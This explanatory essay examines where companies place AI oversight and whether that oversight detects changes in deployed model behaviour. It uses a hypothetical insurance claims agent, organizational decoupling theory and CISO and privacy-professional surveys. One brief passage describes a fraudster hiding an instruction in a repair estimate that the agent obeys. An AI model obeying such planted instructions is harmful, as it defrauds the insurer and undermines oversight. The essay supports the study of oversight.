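# Where Companies Place AI Oversight, and Whether It Tracks What the Models Do

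## AI oversight inside a company that uses AI

AI oversight is the work of deciding which AI systems a company's staff may use and for what, checking how those systems perform, and stepping in when they go wrong. Companies often give this work to an existing department, such as security, compliance or IT, alongside its other duties. The placement of AI oversight means the department responsible for it and the person that department reports to.

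Which department oversees AI could matter a lot or very little. Departments differ in what information they get and what they usually count as a failure. Security staff look for intruders and compliance staff look for broken rules, but an AI system can make expensive mistakes without an intruder or an obvious rule violation. A company can have an AI policy without anyone in charge finding out about those mistakes.

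### Developers and deployers

A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer uses one in its own work. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU AI Act, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use. The Act's word for a developer is "provider". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions whose main duties start in January 2027, uses the terms "developer" and "deployer".

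EU and Colorado law differ on companies that build the AI they use. In the EU, an insurer that writes its own claims software and runs it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. In Colorado, a firm that builds a system for internal purposes and offers it to nobody else is only a deployer.

Where to put oversight is mainly a problem for deployers, the companies that use AI in their work. A developer measures what its model does as part of building it, but for an insurer or a hospital the model is one tool among many. The model usually came from outside, and the company has to fit its supervision into departments set up for other purposes. The deployer also uses the model on real cases. A developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still know very little about how it handles one insurer's hail claims in May. Model behaviour here means what a deployed system outputs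 and does on the cases it meets in use, including how often it goes wrong.

That behaviour can change even if the deployer does nothing. Sometimes the developer updates the system. Under the Colorado law, a developer must tell deployers "within a reasonable time" about "material updates", meaning changes likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in its intended use. The section does not specify a number of days, and the developer makes the first judgement about what is material. Performance can also change when the software stays the same. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, defines "model drift" as the decay of a model's performance over time, for instance because the data it processes in use no longer resemble its training data.

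### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer handles claims with an AI agent, a system that can take actions through software tools rather than only produce text. The agent reads the form, photographs, repair estimates and policy in each claim file. If it finds the claim valid and the sum is below a set limit, it orders the payment itself. Larger or doubtful claims go to a human adjuster.

The insurer bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a third company's language model. EU law calls such a vendor a "downstream provider". Because the vendor sits between the insurer and the company that trained the model, the insurer may not hear directly from that company when it changes the model.

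### Security, compliance and safety

Companies often merge the aims of security, compliance and safety when they set up AI oversight. Security means keeping attackers out. Compliance means meeting outside obligations, such as laws, regulators' rules and contracts. Safety means preventing harmful outcomes, whether or not an attacker causes them.

The claims agent can fail at each of them separately. If a fraudster hides an instruction in a repair estimate and the agent obeys it, security has failed. If the insurer forgets to tell customers in Colorado that an automated system influences decisions on their claims, it has broken a rule, even if every payment was correct. The agent might also pay only for the parts when an estimate lists parts and labour separately. Some customers would then get too little money, and many would not know it, even though nobody attacked the system and all the notices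 went out on time.

The Wisconsin bulletin shows that compliance and safety overlap only in part. The insurance standards behind it require decisions that are not "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", so the underpayments above would probably break a rule as well as harm people. But the bulletin's central term, "Adverse Consumer Outcome", covers only decisions that hurt a consumer in a way that violates those standards. An agent that overpays thousands of small claims produces no such outcome, though it costs the insurer money and perhaps, in time, its policyholders too, through their premiums.

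The merger is easy because all three groups talk about risks, controls, monitoring and incidents. To a security team, an incident is normally a breach or an attempted breach. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" can be a malfunction, if it leads to a harm the Act lists, such as a death or serious damage to property. Two people can therefore agree that the company "monitors AI incidents" while thinking of quite different events.

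### The departments and the three lines

The security department, under the chief information security officer (CISO), protects systems and data against intruders and controls who has access to what. IT, under the chief information officer (CIO), buys, installs and runs the company's software. Compliance, under the chief compliance officer (CCO), turns outside rules into procedures, trains staff in them and checks that staff follow them. The legal department advises on what the law requires, negotiates contracts, including those with AI vendors, and defends the company in disputes. The risk department, under the chief risk officer (CRO), estimates what could go wrong across the company and what it would cost, and proposes limits. Internal auditors examine how well the other departments do their jobs and report to the board.

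Some companies add a central AI office, which writes company-wide rules for AI, keeps the list of systems and reviews proposals for new ones. A board committee is a group of directors who follow one subject, such as audit or risk, for the full board. These directors mostly depend on what employees choose to report. The working committees that the Wisconsin regulator suggests, by contrast, consist of employees from units such as claims, underwriting, data science, compliance and legal, who may see the system at work.

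The three lines model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), sorts these groups by their relation to risk. The IIA published the current version on July 8, 2026, replacing an earlier position paper. The first line is the managers who run an operation, own its risks and design its controls. For the claims agent, that is the head of claims. The second line is specialists, typically in risk and compliance, who give the first line expertise and support, monitor it and challenge it. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) says these specialists keep enough distance from operations to notice patterns. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of the other two.

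The updated Three Lines Model does not specify who should oversee AI, and it is unclear in the hard cases. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* (2026), points out that information security staff design and operate controls, which is first-line work, but also advise and challenge others, which is second-line work. Earlier versions indicated what second-line roles might cover, but the new one gives no examples. Marks, a long-standing critic, doubts that it would change any decision a board or senior manager makes. That seems a bit harsh, because the model makes one distinction that matters for AI oversight. In the earlier position paper, the IIA wrote that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, so a CCO with a direct line to the board is still part of management. Internal audit is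 independent, but only of work it does not do itself, so if auditors ran AI oversight, someone else would have to check it.

Regulators mostly let companies choose where to place AI oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources for this. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, the rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses now take effect on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. The claims agent may fall outside these rules anyway. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the insurance entry on that list covers risk assessment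 and pricing in life and health insurance, with no mention of paying claims. Wisconsin's regulator goes a little further and wants senior managers who answer to the board or a board committee to be responsible, but it lets the insurer choose which ones.

Consultants tend to recommend dividing responsibility for AI oversight. Deloitte argued in 2026 that no single function can manage every AI risk from end to end, and proposed that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and an owner for risk oversight. The CISO would connect these owners without becoming the default owner of the result. This division may not work as cleanly in practice. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) carried a warning that CISOs could be blamed for AI incidents they have no power to prevent.

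### What the papers record

AI oversight produces documents wherever a company places it. Wisconsin's bulletin follows a model text from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Both call for a written AI program and warn insurers that examiners may ask for the documents behind it. For the hypothetical claims agent, a tidy file might look like this.

| Paper | What it records | Facts about behaviour it may miss |
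|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | The agent's name, vendor, purpose and owner | Whether the language model underneath has changed since the entry |
| Risk assessment | The harms staff expected, a rating and the planned controls | How often the agent pays a wrong sum, and on which kinds of claim |
| Policy | What the agent may do and when an adjuster must review | Whether adjusters read the file or just accept the agent's suggestion |
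| Vendor attestation | The vendor's statement that it tested and secured the product | How the agent performs on this insurer's own claims |
| Sign-off | Who approved the agent, and when | Everything the agent has done since |

These documents are still useful. Without an inventory, an insurer may not know that the agent is running, and a sign-off names a person whom others can hold to account. Documents can also record how the agent behaves. Wisconsin's regulator lists validation and retesting among the controls it expects an insurer to address. The methods it mentions include comparing a model's results on unseen data during development with its results after launch, and checking the model against expert review. If the insurer had adjusters rework a sample of the agent's payments every week and filed the error counts, its paperwork would include the information missing from the table's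 last column.

The pull toward the other kind of record is fairly strong, though, because outside requirements often stop short of error rates. Colorado's law obliges deployers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", and its examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of mitigation changes. The law does name insurance claims among the decisions it covers, although the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the official summary, notes that some entities are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations. In the EU, a financial institution that uses a high-risk system and follows the internal-governance rules of financial services law counts as having met the AI Act's basic duty to monitor that system. Deloitte's suggested measures of good AI governance include the share of agents with an owner, the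 share with suitably limited access, the time needed to revoke access and the time needed to contain an incident. A claims agent could score perfectly on all of these and pay one claim in ten wrongly. (Deloitte does say elsewhere in the same article that companies should be able to detect changes in an agent's behaviour. It just doesn't turn that into a measure.)

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, states, "An organizational chart is not an oversight control." It asks instead for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" similarly requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Both bear more directly on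 what the agent does than a signature does, but a company can write either into a policy without anyone checking that staff follow it.

### The question

Suppose the vendor moves the claims agent to a newer language model. The new model is better at most things, but it accepts undated photographs as proof of damage, so the agent starts paying claims it used to refer to an adjuster.

If the agent's behaviour changed in this way next week, whose records or decisions would change, and how soon?

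If the company had nothing in place beyond the papers in the table, perhaps nobody would notice the change for some time. Security staff would see the same accounts using the same permissions. IT staff would see a system that was running, possibly faster than before. The approval in the compliance file would still match the product's name. The head of claims might notice fewer files reaching the adjusters and take it as good news. An internal auditor might find the change, but only when the claims department was next due for an audit.

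Oversight tracks a model when the overseers' records and decisions change as the model's behaviour changes. One test is to imagine two insurers with identical policies, committees and approvals, where one insurer's agent makes twice as many errors as the other's. If the overseers' files and decisions would be the same at both companies, their oversight does not track the agent, however much work goes into it. Organizational researchers use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between formal structure and actual work or results.

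Records and decisions need separate attention, because a dashboard can show a rising error count while nobody acts on it and the wrong payments continue. Acting might mean lowering the payment limit, sending undated photographs back to adjusters or switching the agent off, but the people watching the dashboard may lack the authority to do any of these. Tracking should also cover improvements, since an overseer would have grounds to raise the limit if the agent became more accurate.

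How soon someone responds to a change matters more for an agent than for a system that only advises. The claims agent pays without waiting for anyone, so wrong payments continue each day until someone responds, and the insurer will never recover some of that money.

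## Theory of why organizations adopt rules that do not govern their work

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) questioned the standard explanation for why organizations have formal structures, meaning their charts of offices and departments and the goals and policies that tie them together. According to that explanation, large organizations need formal structure to coordinate complicated work, and well-coordinated ones beat their competitors. But researchers who studied organizations from the inside kept finding that staff broke rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. If formal structure often doesn't govern the work, the need for coordination can't fully explain why organizations keep adding to it.

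### How structure and work come apart

Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt rules that do not govern their work to gain legitimacy. People share beliefs about which offices and procedures a responsible organization has, and laws, professional bodies, public opinion and courts' ideas of negligence reinforce them. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs "myths". A myth in this sense can be true, but people take it for granted without checking whether the offices and procedures improve the work. Adopting them makes it easier for an organization to get loans, donations and official approval, and keeps it from looking careless.

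Their smallest example is the No Smoking sign, which a company needs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. Economic forecasts are a more telling case. Perhaps nobody at the company reads or believes them, but they reassure investors beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can produce them to show that they decided prudently. An AI risk assessment could serve an insurer in the same way after a bad month of claims. (The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman later studied how American courts came to accept structures of this kind as evidence of compliance.)

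Rules that earn legitimacy cause trouble because they are general, while work consists of particular cases. A bus company has to serve its required routes even if few people ride them. A sick worker has to see a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and this matters more than whether the treatment works. The rules also come from different sources and contradict one another, so professions within an organization claim responsibility for the same work and programs compete for the same authority. In schools, Meyer and Rowan noted, anyone from a government to an individual teacher may claim the right to decide what pupils learn. Something similar could happen with the claims agent if security, compliance and the claims department each had a policy on what the agent may do.

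Meyer and Rowan considered partial solutions for an organization whose structure follows outside rules that don't fit its work. It can ignore the rules and lose support, admit that its structure doesn't fit the work, or promise reforms, which implies that the present structure is wrong. The stable solution is decoupling, in which the organization keeps the structure but lets the work go on without it. According to their fourth proposition, attempts to control and coordinate activities in such organizations cause conflict and reduce legitimacy, so organizations separate the elements of structure from the work and from each other. For example, the compliance and security departments can have contradictory rules for an AI agent without anyone having to discover the contradiction.

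This works only if nobody inspects the work closely. Where the gap between rules and work is large, a serious inspection would mainly document the gap and signal to staff that their superiors doubt them. The sixth proposition is therefore that such organizations try to minimize inspection and evaluation, both by their own managers and by outsiders. They make their goals vaguer, as when hospitals say they "treat" patients rather than cure them. They also remove or hide data on technical performance. For example, hospitals try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

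This claim about data bears most directly on AI oversight. If it is right, error rates are missing from companies' files for a reason, and requiring more documents may not get companies to include them. A department that reports how many AI systems it has reviewed, but not how many payments were wrong, has made the same substitution as a hospital that counts treatments rather than cures.

Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government offices usually accept credentials and broad categories at face value, because a settled relationship is easier to maintain than a program of inspections. Meyer and Rowan didn't regard this as fraud, and they took no position on whether it makes organizations less effective overall. Staff who trust one another often work hard informally to make up for rules that do not fit. That is a reasonable defence of a school, but it is weaker for the claims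 agent, because the agent took over the work of the people who might notice a bad payment and quietly fix it.

Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but reported no data of their own. They proposed tests of it, such as whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include economic projections.

### Outputs that are easy or hard to evaluate

Meyer and Rowan placed organizations on a scale, from those that succeed by making things people can evaluate to those that succeed by looking the way people expect. They predicted much less decoupling among the first group. Customers and governments can inspect a car and take legal action over a bad one, but it is harder to discredit a high school graduate that way. Carmakers therefore have to keep their formal structure fairly close to their actual work, while schools can survive by having the right teachers, subjects and certificates.

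AI output can be easy or hard to evaluate, depending on the task and on who is evaluating it. An insurer can evaluate an agent's claims payment about as easily as a car, because the policy largely determines the right amount and an adjuster can recalculate it. Customers see only their own payment and may not know how to check it. A regulator's examiner mostly sees what the insurer has put in the file. The company therefore mostly needs approval from outsiders, who can't evaluate the output as easily as its own staff can.

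Written advice is harder to score than a payment, but its errors can still be discovered. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that in October 2023 New York City published an AI plan with principles of accountability, fairness and transparency, and created the post of algorithm management and policy officer. By early 2024 the city was under scrutiny because its chatbot for small-business owners gave misleading advice about regulations. The plan was only months old, so the case shows little more than that good principles and bad answers can coexist for a while.

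The technology doesn't settle where an output falls on the scale, because organizations and the people around them redefine outputs, as Meyer and Rowan pointed out. American schools, for instance, moved from specific training under strict standards to vaguer services that people judged by certificates. An insurer can make its agent's output easy to evaluate by defining wrong payments and having adjusters count them. But if it defines success as "an approved system operating within policy", hardly anyone could show that the agent had failed.

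Overpayments, however, reduce the insurer's profit, while underpayments mostly hurt customers. Meyer and Rowan's reasoning implies that a company would check its agent closely where errors cost it money, and loosely where oversight mainly reassures outsiders. The insurer could therefore have good figures on overpayments and none on underpayments.

### Why companies copy one another

The search for legitimacy explains why a company wants some recognizable form of AI oversight, but not why it picks the form its competitors have. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* reports that in the early 1980s the sociologist Walter Powell noticed colourfully dressed students dashing into bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in business clothes. He and Paul DiMaggio wanted to know what makes organizations grow alike, as the students had. Talking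 About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism* explains that Max Weber used "iron cage" to describe a bureaucracy so efficient at controlling people that nobody could escape it.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983; reprinted 2000) describes three pressures behind this growing similarity, which it calls isomorphism. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organizations that a company depends on. For example, insurers in any state that uses the NAIC's model text on AI will tend to write similar programs. Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy respected competitors when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because security or compliance officers who trained the same way bring the same ideas to every employer.

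DiMaggio and Powell linked these pressures to dependence on a few sources of support, vague goals, poorly understood technology and strong professions. All four are common in AI oversight, which makes it hard to learn from common practice. If most insurers gave AI oversight to their CISO, it could be because CISOs do it well, or because the first few insurers chose the CISO and the rest followed.

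*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) forecasts that organizations in high-stakes sectors will converge on the same approval chains, labels and audit procedures for documents that people write with AI, while their daily work continues to differ. In 1977, Meyer and Rowan made the same general point about industries.

But similarity between companies doesn't show that the rules they share are empty, since companies can copy rules that work. In their review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson also warn that many researchers treated similarity as the cause of a practice's spread, when the original idea was that the spread of practices may make organizations similar.

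### Two forms of decoupling

Most later research studied only policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a rule but doesn't carry it out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this focus hid another kind, means-ends decoupling, which had become more common and did more damage. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out the rule, but the rule fails to achieve its purpose.

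Suppose the insurer's policy requires adjusters to re-examine fifty of the claims agent's payments every week. If they stop after a busy month but someone keeps signing the log, that is policy-practice decoupling. Means-ends decoupling can occur even when they re-examine all fifty. Suppose they use a form for checking that the photographs are present and legible, but the vendor's new model has begun to accept undated photographs. The adjusters find nothing wrong because the form doesn't cover dates, and the bad payments continue.

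Anyone who sat with the adjusters for a week would discover the skipped reviews. Finding the faulty form would require comparing the payments with what the insurer owed, because adjusters using it would be doing exactly what the policy requires.

Researchers define "ends" differently. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) meant the organization's main goals, so a company's recycling program could recycle a great deal and still count as decoupled because it does little for the core business. Later researchers studying social responsibility examine whether a practice achieves the goal of the policy behind it. That meaning is more useful for AI oversight, where the goal might be fewer wrong payments.

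Bromley and colleagues trace policy-practice decoupling to a lack of will or capacity. More monitoring and transparency can reduce it, but Bromley and Powell thought these would help much less with means-ends decoupling. They expected the latter where organizations are under pressure to account for themselves and it is hard to see how an activity leads to a result. If they are right, tougher inspections could turn the first form into the second. At the insurer, adjusters would go back to reviewing fifty claims a week and the log would be accurate, but customers would get the same wrong payments.

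Bromley and Powell also named three consequences of trying to monitor work when nobody knows which activities produce the result. Internal structures become more complex, organizations constantly reform, and monitoring takes resources away from core goals. At the insurer, one team might review claims, another might check the reviews, and a committee might reconcile their reports. After each embarrassing payment, the committee would revise the form because it had no figures to show whether the old one had helped. Experienced adjusters would spend hours on forms instead of recalculating payments.

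Counting policies reveals little about how people use them. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first one, but the documents they called plans varied greatly, and so did how people used them. A questionnaire with only the question "do you have a plan?" would have grouped all 93 together.

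They also quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who saw the creation of special units to handle outside audits as a first sign of decoupling. A new AI governance office might be such a unit, but it might also be the first group in the company with time to count wrong payments, so its existence alone doesn't show whether the company has decoupled its rules from its work.

### Faking, muddling and learning

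Meyer and Rowan mostly left open how far managers plan these gaps. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen studied this question at 17 multinationals with policies on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning social and environmental commitments beyond what the law requires. They grouped the firms in twos and threes by industry and size, each group with at least one firm that carried out its policies and one that did so less well. Between late 2005 and early 2007, they held 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions.

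The 17 firms were nearly identical on paper. All of them mentioned social benefit in their mission statements, published ethics codes and reported at least partly under the same guidelines. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary set of principles, and the one that had not was among the firms that did the most in practice.

Three firms were faking their commitment to corporate social responsibility (CSR). Outsiders in their industries couldn't easily see what companies did, and the executives thought of CSR mainly as a way to limit risk and disagreed about what it involved. Three other firms had similar gaps between policy and practice, but with little sign of a plan to deceive. Their executives disagreed, outsiders made conflicting demands, and practice depended heavily on how local managers interpreted the policy. At one of these firms, a technology company given the pseudonym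 TECHNIC, a campaigner who had visited its Chinese factories thought that even headquarters staff knew too little about conditions there.

One of the muddling firms was a chemical company. Chemical emissions are public, and outsiders in that industry were among the best informed in the study. Good information about outcomes seems to make faking harder, but someone still has to act on it.

Crilly and colleagues also recorded where each firm had put the responsible unit. In the three faking firms, it belonged to communications or corporate relations, whose job is to deal with outsiders. In the three firms that carried out their policies because their managers largely agreed on what the company owed society, the unit or a joint council included people from the main business functions. This bears directly on the placement of AI oversight, but it's weak evidence because placement was not among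 the four conditions the researchers tested. The cause could also run the other way, since a firm that mostly wants good publicity would naturally put the unit in communications.

A willing overseer may not be enough either. At MINER, one of the faking firms, the executive in charge of compliance wanted colleagues to pay more attention to safety and the environment but made no progress, because the company judged results only in financial terms. By the method's own measure, the combinations of conditions that Crilly and colleagues found accounted for only 58 percent of the decoupling and 67 percent of the implementation.

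The timing of an observation also matters. CAPITAL, a bank in the sample, met the conditions for carrying out its policy but had a mediocre record. It had adopted the policy only in 2004, and its ratings later improved. Someone who visited only in 2005 might have concluded that the gap between policy and practice was permanent.

A rule that an organization adopts only for show can later come to govern its work. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had officially adopted a formal budgeting method, while its managers kept allocating money as they saw fit. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who knew how to use the method. These recruits believed in it, and as they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use it for actual decisions. Similarly, an insurer that hires a statistician to write validation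 reports for the regulator may find that the statistician wants someone to act on them. Tilcsik studied a single agency, so his work shows that this can happen but not how often.

None of this shows whether a policy achieves its purpose once staff carry it out. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which made serious efforts to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain. Years later, those efforts had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

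The study compared four multinationals, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. Staff at a mining company and a water utility learned what was happening at particular sites and adapted their practices to fit. A second mining company and a tobacco company gathered information from across the firm and used it to make practices uniform. The gap between the practices and their purpose was small at the first two companies and large at the other two. Managers at all four ranked regulation as the strongest outside pressure, so differences in the kind of pressure probably don't explain the result.

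The evidence is limited because the researchers had no common measure of results and judged success by what managers and the intended beneficiaries thought of a program. A tobacco company may also struggle to benefit society for reasons that have little to do with how it runs its programs, so the comparison between the two mining companies is fairer.

Crilly and colleagues measured whether firms carried out their policies, and found that agreement across a company went with better implementation. Athanasopoulou and colleagues measured whether the policies worked, so the two findings can both hold. Uniform rules could help a company carry out its policies but make those policies less effective. The insurer might need a company-wide rule to make sure that every department checks its AI systems at all, while the claims team might need the freedom to add a question about dates as soon as undated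 photographs become a problem.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues point out that outsiders find the experimental approach harder to evaluate. An examiner who compares files from twenty insurers can see at once which use the standard form, but needs much longer to judge whether a local change to the form was a good idea. The examiner may therefore prefer the approach that works less well.

### The theory applied to AI

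Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed earlier research on why organizations struggle to put their AI principles into effect, and concluded that both forms of decoupling can explain it. Horneber gives a central role to the people who work on AI, who can act as "institutional entrepreneurs" and push for new ways of working, or as "custodians" and protect the existing ones. That fits well with Tilcsik's recruits. However, known failures are fairly easy to sort into two categories afterwards. A real test, which the theory could fail, might compare it with the simpler explanation that many organizations lack the staff or the tools.

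In ordinary decoupling, a new committee leaves the work as it was. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes that under some conditions more regulation leads companies to build more governance, and that this added governance worsens their control over AI. Frimpong describes four ways this could happen: authority scatters across departments, companies set up bodies that look good but have no power, vendors gain control over systems for which the company remains accountable, and layers of approval slow intervention.

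The claims agent shows how approval layers might do harm. Before the insurer had an AI committee, the head of claims could lower the agent's payment limit in an afternoon. Now the same change needs approval from compliance, security, legal and the committee, which meets once a month. The insurer has better records of its decisions, but it pays more bad claims while it waits for approval.

Frimpong presents six propositions as exploratory and tests none of them. He does not argue against regulation or expect inversion everywhere, but he thinks inversion is most likely where AI systems are complex, companies depend heavily on vendors and the overseers have little authority to begin with. Some of the propositions could be tested. The fourth, that added procedure slows intervention, needs little more than the dates on which companies noticed a problem and acted on it. The fifth, that organizations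 with a lot of formal governance and weak authority are more likely to experience inversion, is nearly circular, because those two traits are also the signs he lists for recognizing inversion.

### Findings that would count against the theory

A theory with this many parts can explain almost any result. If staff ignore a rule, that is policy-practice decoupling, and if they follow it while errors continue, that is means-ends decoupling. If errors fall, someone can still say that the company's work happened to match its formal structure. Researchers can prevent this by stating beforehand what the oversight is supposed to achieve, by when, and which results would be surprising. The predictions below apply the theory to AI oversight.

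| Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Companies under the same regulator have similar AI policies and committees but very different checks on what their systems do | The checks are about as similar as the documents |
| Companies have few figures on errors that hurt only outsiders, even where counting them is cheap | Companies routinely count such errors although nobody requires it |
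| When a model's error rate changes, the overseers' records and decisions mostly stay the same | Records and decisions change soon afterwards, even at companies that set up oversight because of outside pressure |
| Tougher inspection leads to more checks without fewer errors | Errors fall at the inspected companies and not at similar companies that escaped the inspections |

Companies may lack error rates simply because they don't know how to measure them, so missing figures alone don't confirm the prediction. The insurer's two kinds of error help separate these explanations. If the insurer counts neither overpayments nor underpayments, ignorance or cost could fully explain the missing figures. If it counts overpayments carefully but never looks for underpayments, it knows how to count errors, and Meyer and Rowan's explanation becomes much more plausible.

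The last row tests Bromley and Powell's theory more than Meyer and Rowan's. If tougher inspection reliably cut errors, means-ends decoupling would be a smaller problem for AI oversight than Bromley and Powell suggest. But companies might still avoid inspection whenever they could, as Meyer and Rowan's 1977 theory predicts.

The theory describes what organizations tend to do, so one exemplary insurer would not refute it. A pattern across many companies, or a change at the same companies over time, would be better evidence.

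The theory leads to mixed predictions about whether it matters which department oversees AI. If every department mainly has to satisfy the same regulators, customers and directors, then moving the job from compliance to security should change little except the name of the department responsible. The firms that Crilly and colleagues studied provide weak evidence that a unit with ties to the people who do the work does better than one focused on outside parties. The pure legitimacy account would be hard to defend if companies moved oversight to another department, kept the same AI systems and outside rules, and then caught changes in a model's behaviour much sooner than before.

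## Surveys and interviews with people who oversee AI

The theory predicts that companies will have similar offices and committees for AI but very different checks on what their systems do. To test this, researchers need to know who oversees AI at a given company and what that person does. So far they have mostly found out through questionnaires and interviews.

### Who holds the job

The most detailed recent figures come from IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, an executive search firm. They asked 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) which executive has primary accountability for AI governance, the usual business term for AI oversight. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) gives the answers by company size.

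| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO holds the job | CIO holds the job | Most common holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | CISO |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | CIO |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

In each group, between 15% and 19% of the CISOs said that no single executive was accountable.

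The fall in the CISO's share from 26% to 11% is far larger than chance would normally produce in groups of this size. The further fall to 7% could be due to chance, since 7% of 73 people is only about five. Among the largest companies, the chief AI officer leads the CIO by only about three respondents, which is too few to conclude that big companies have settled on a chief AI officer. Roughly a third of them had given the job to some other executive.

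Only CISOs answered the survey, so it excluded companies without one. Many smaller companies have no CISO, so the 26% probably overstates how often security teams oversee AI at small companies.

Even where the CISO oversees AI, IT executives may make the final decisions. CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026) cites another IANS and Artico survey, in which 64% of CISOs reported into IT, typically to the CIO or the chief technology officer, and 11% reported to the chief executive. A company that moves AI oversight from IT to security may therefore be moving it one level down in the same hierarchy.

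Large companies have been quicker than smaller ones to appoint a head of AI security. Among companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65% have one, 18% in a separate post and 47% in a role combined with another leadership job. Among companies under $1 billion, the figures are 6% for separate posts and 38% for combined ones. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, gives much lower figures for smaller companies, 6% and 9%, but these seem to count only separate posts. Hinton describes the head of AI security as a security leader responsible for AI risk. That could include wrong payments by a claims agent, but the title suggests that attacks are the priority.

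Boards have done less. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and between 43% and 48% had no plans for one. These figures probably understate how many boards discuss AI, because a board can assign it to an existing committee. In a survey by The Conference Board, a business research group, audit committees were the most common board committees to oversee AI (summarised in Morrison, 2026, *AI Governance*).

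The Conference Board surveyed 130 executives who work on governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. Of these, 52% said their company had a central AI council or steering committee, and 12% reported no formal coordination. Their biggest worry about AI was cybersecurity and data breaches, followed by privacy, legal liability and regulatory compliance. Mistakes by an AI system don't fit well into any of these categories unless they lead to a lawsuit.

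### Different respondents, different answers

Splunk's *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* reports that 96% of CISOs are responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk, which sells security software, and Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs in July and August 2025, according to Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026). The Splunk and IANS results can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because nearly every CISO may have some responsibility for AI while few have the main responsibility. A company describing "who owns AI" could therefore support very different claims about security's role, depending on which figure it cites.

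Answers also differed by question within a single survey. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on answers that IAPP collected in spring 2024 from more than 670 people in 45 countries. Asked which department had primary responsibility for AI governance, 22% named privacy, 22% legal and compliance, 17% IT and only 5% security. But IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* (2025) shows that 53% named security when asked which departments had gained or would gain additional responsibility. Between 52% and 57% named each of privacy, legal and IT.

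IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* cites a later survey finding that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance duties. A large role for privacy is unsurprising in a survey by a privacy association. Nearly all CISOs also say they work on AI governance. Both groups may be right, but their answers are a poor basis for deciding which department is in charge.

These figures also change as people repeat them. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* states that 67% of companies give privacy the primary responsibility, three times the share in IAPP's 2025 report. In that report, 67% is the share of respondents with the privacy department in charge who were confident that their organization could comply with the EU AI Act. AdExchanger probably confused the two. Even the correct figure is weak evidence about placement, since it measures confidence about complying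 with a law, and some of the respondents were presumably rating their own department.

Security's small share at large companies is more believable than most of these numbers. CISOs reported 7%, and if they exaggerated their own role, the true figure would be lower. IAPP's respondents, who had no reason to favour security, put it at 5%. IT ranks near the top regardless of who answers. In an American Arbitration Association survey of general counsel, technology leaders and other senior executives, IT contributed to AI governance decisions at 80% of organizations, compared with 35% for legal and compliance teams.

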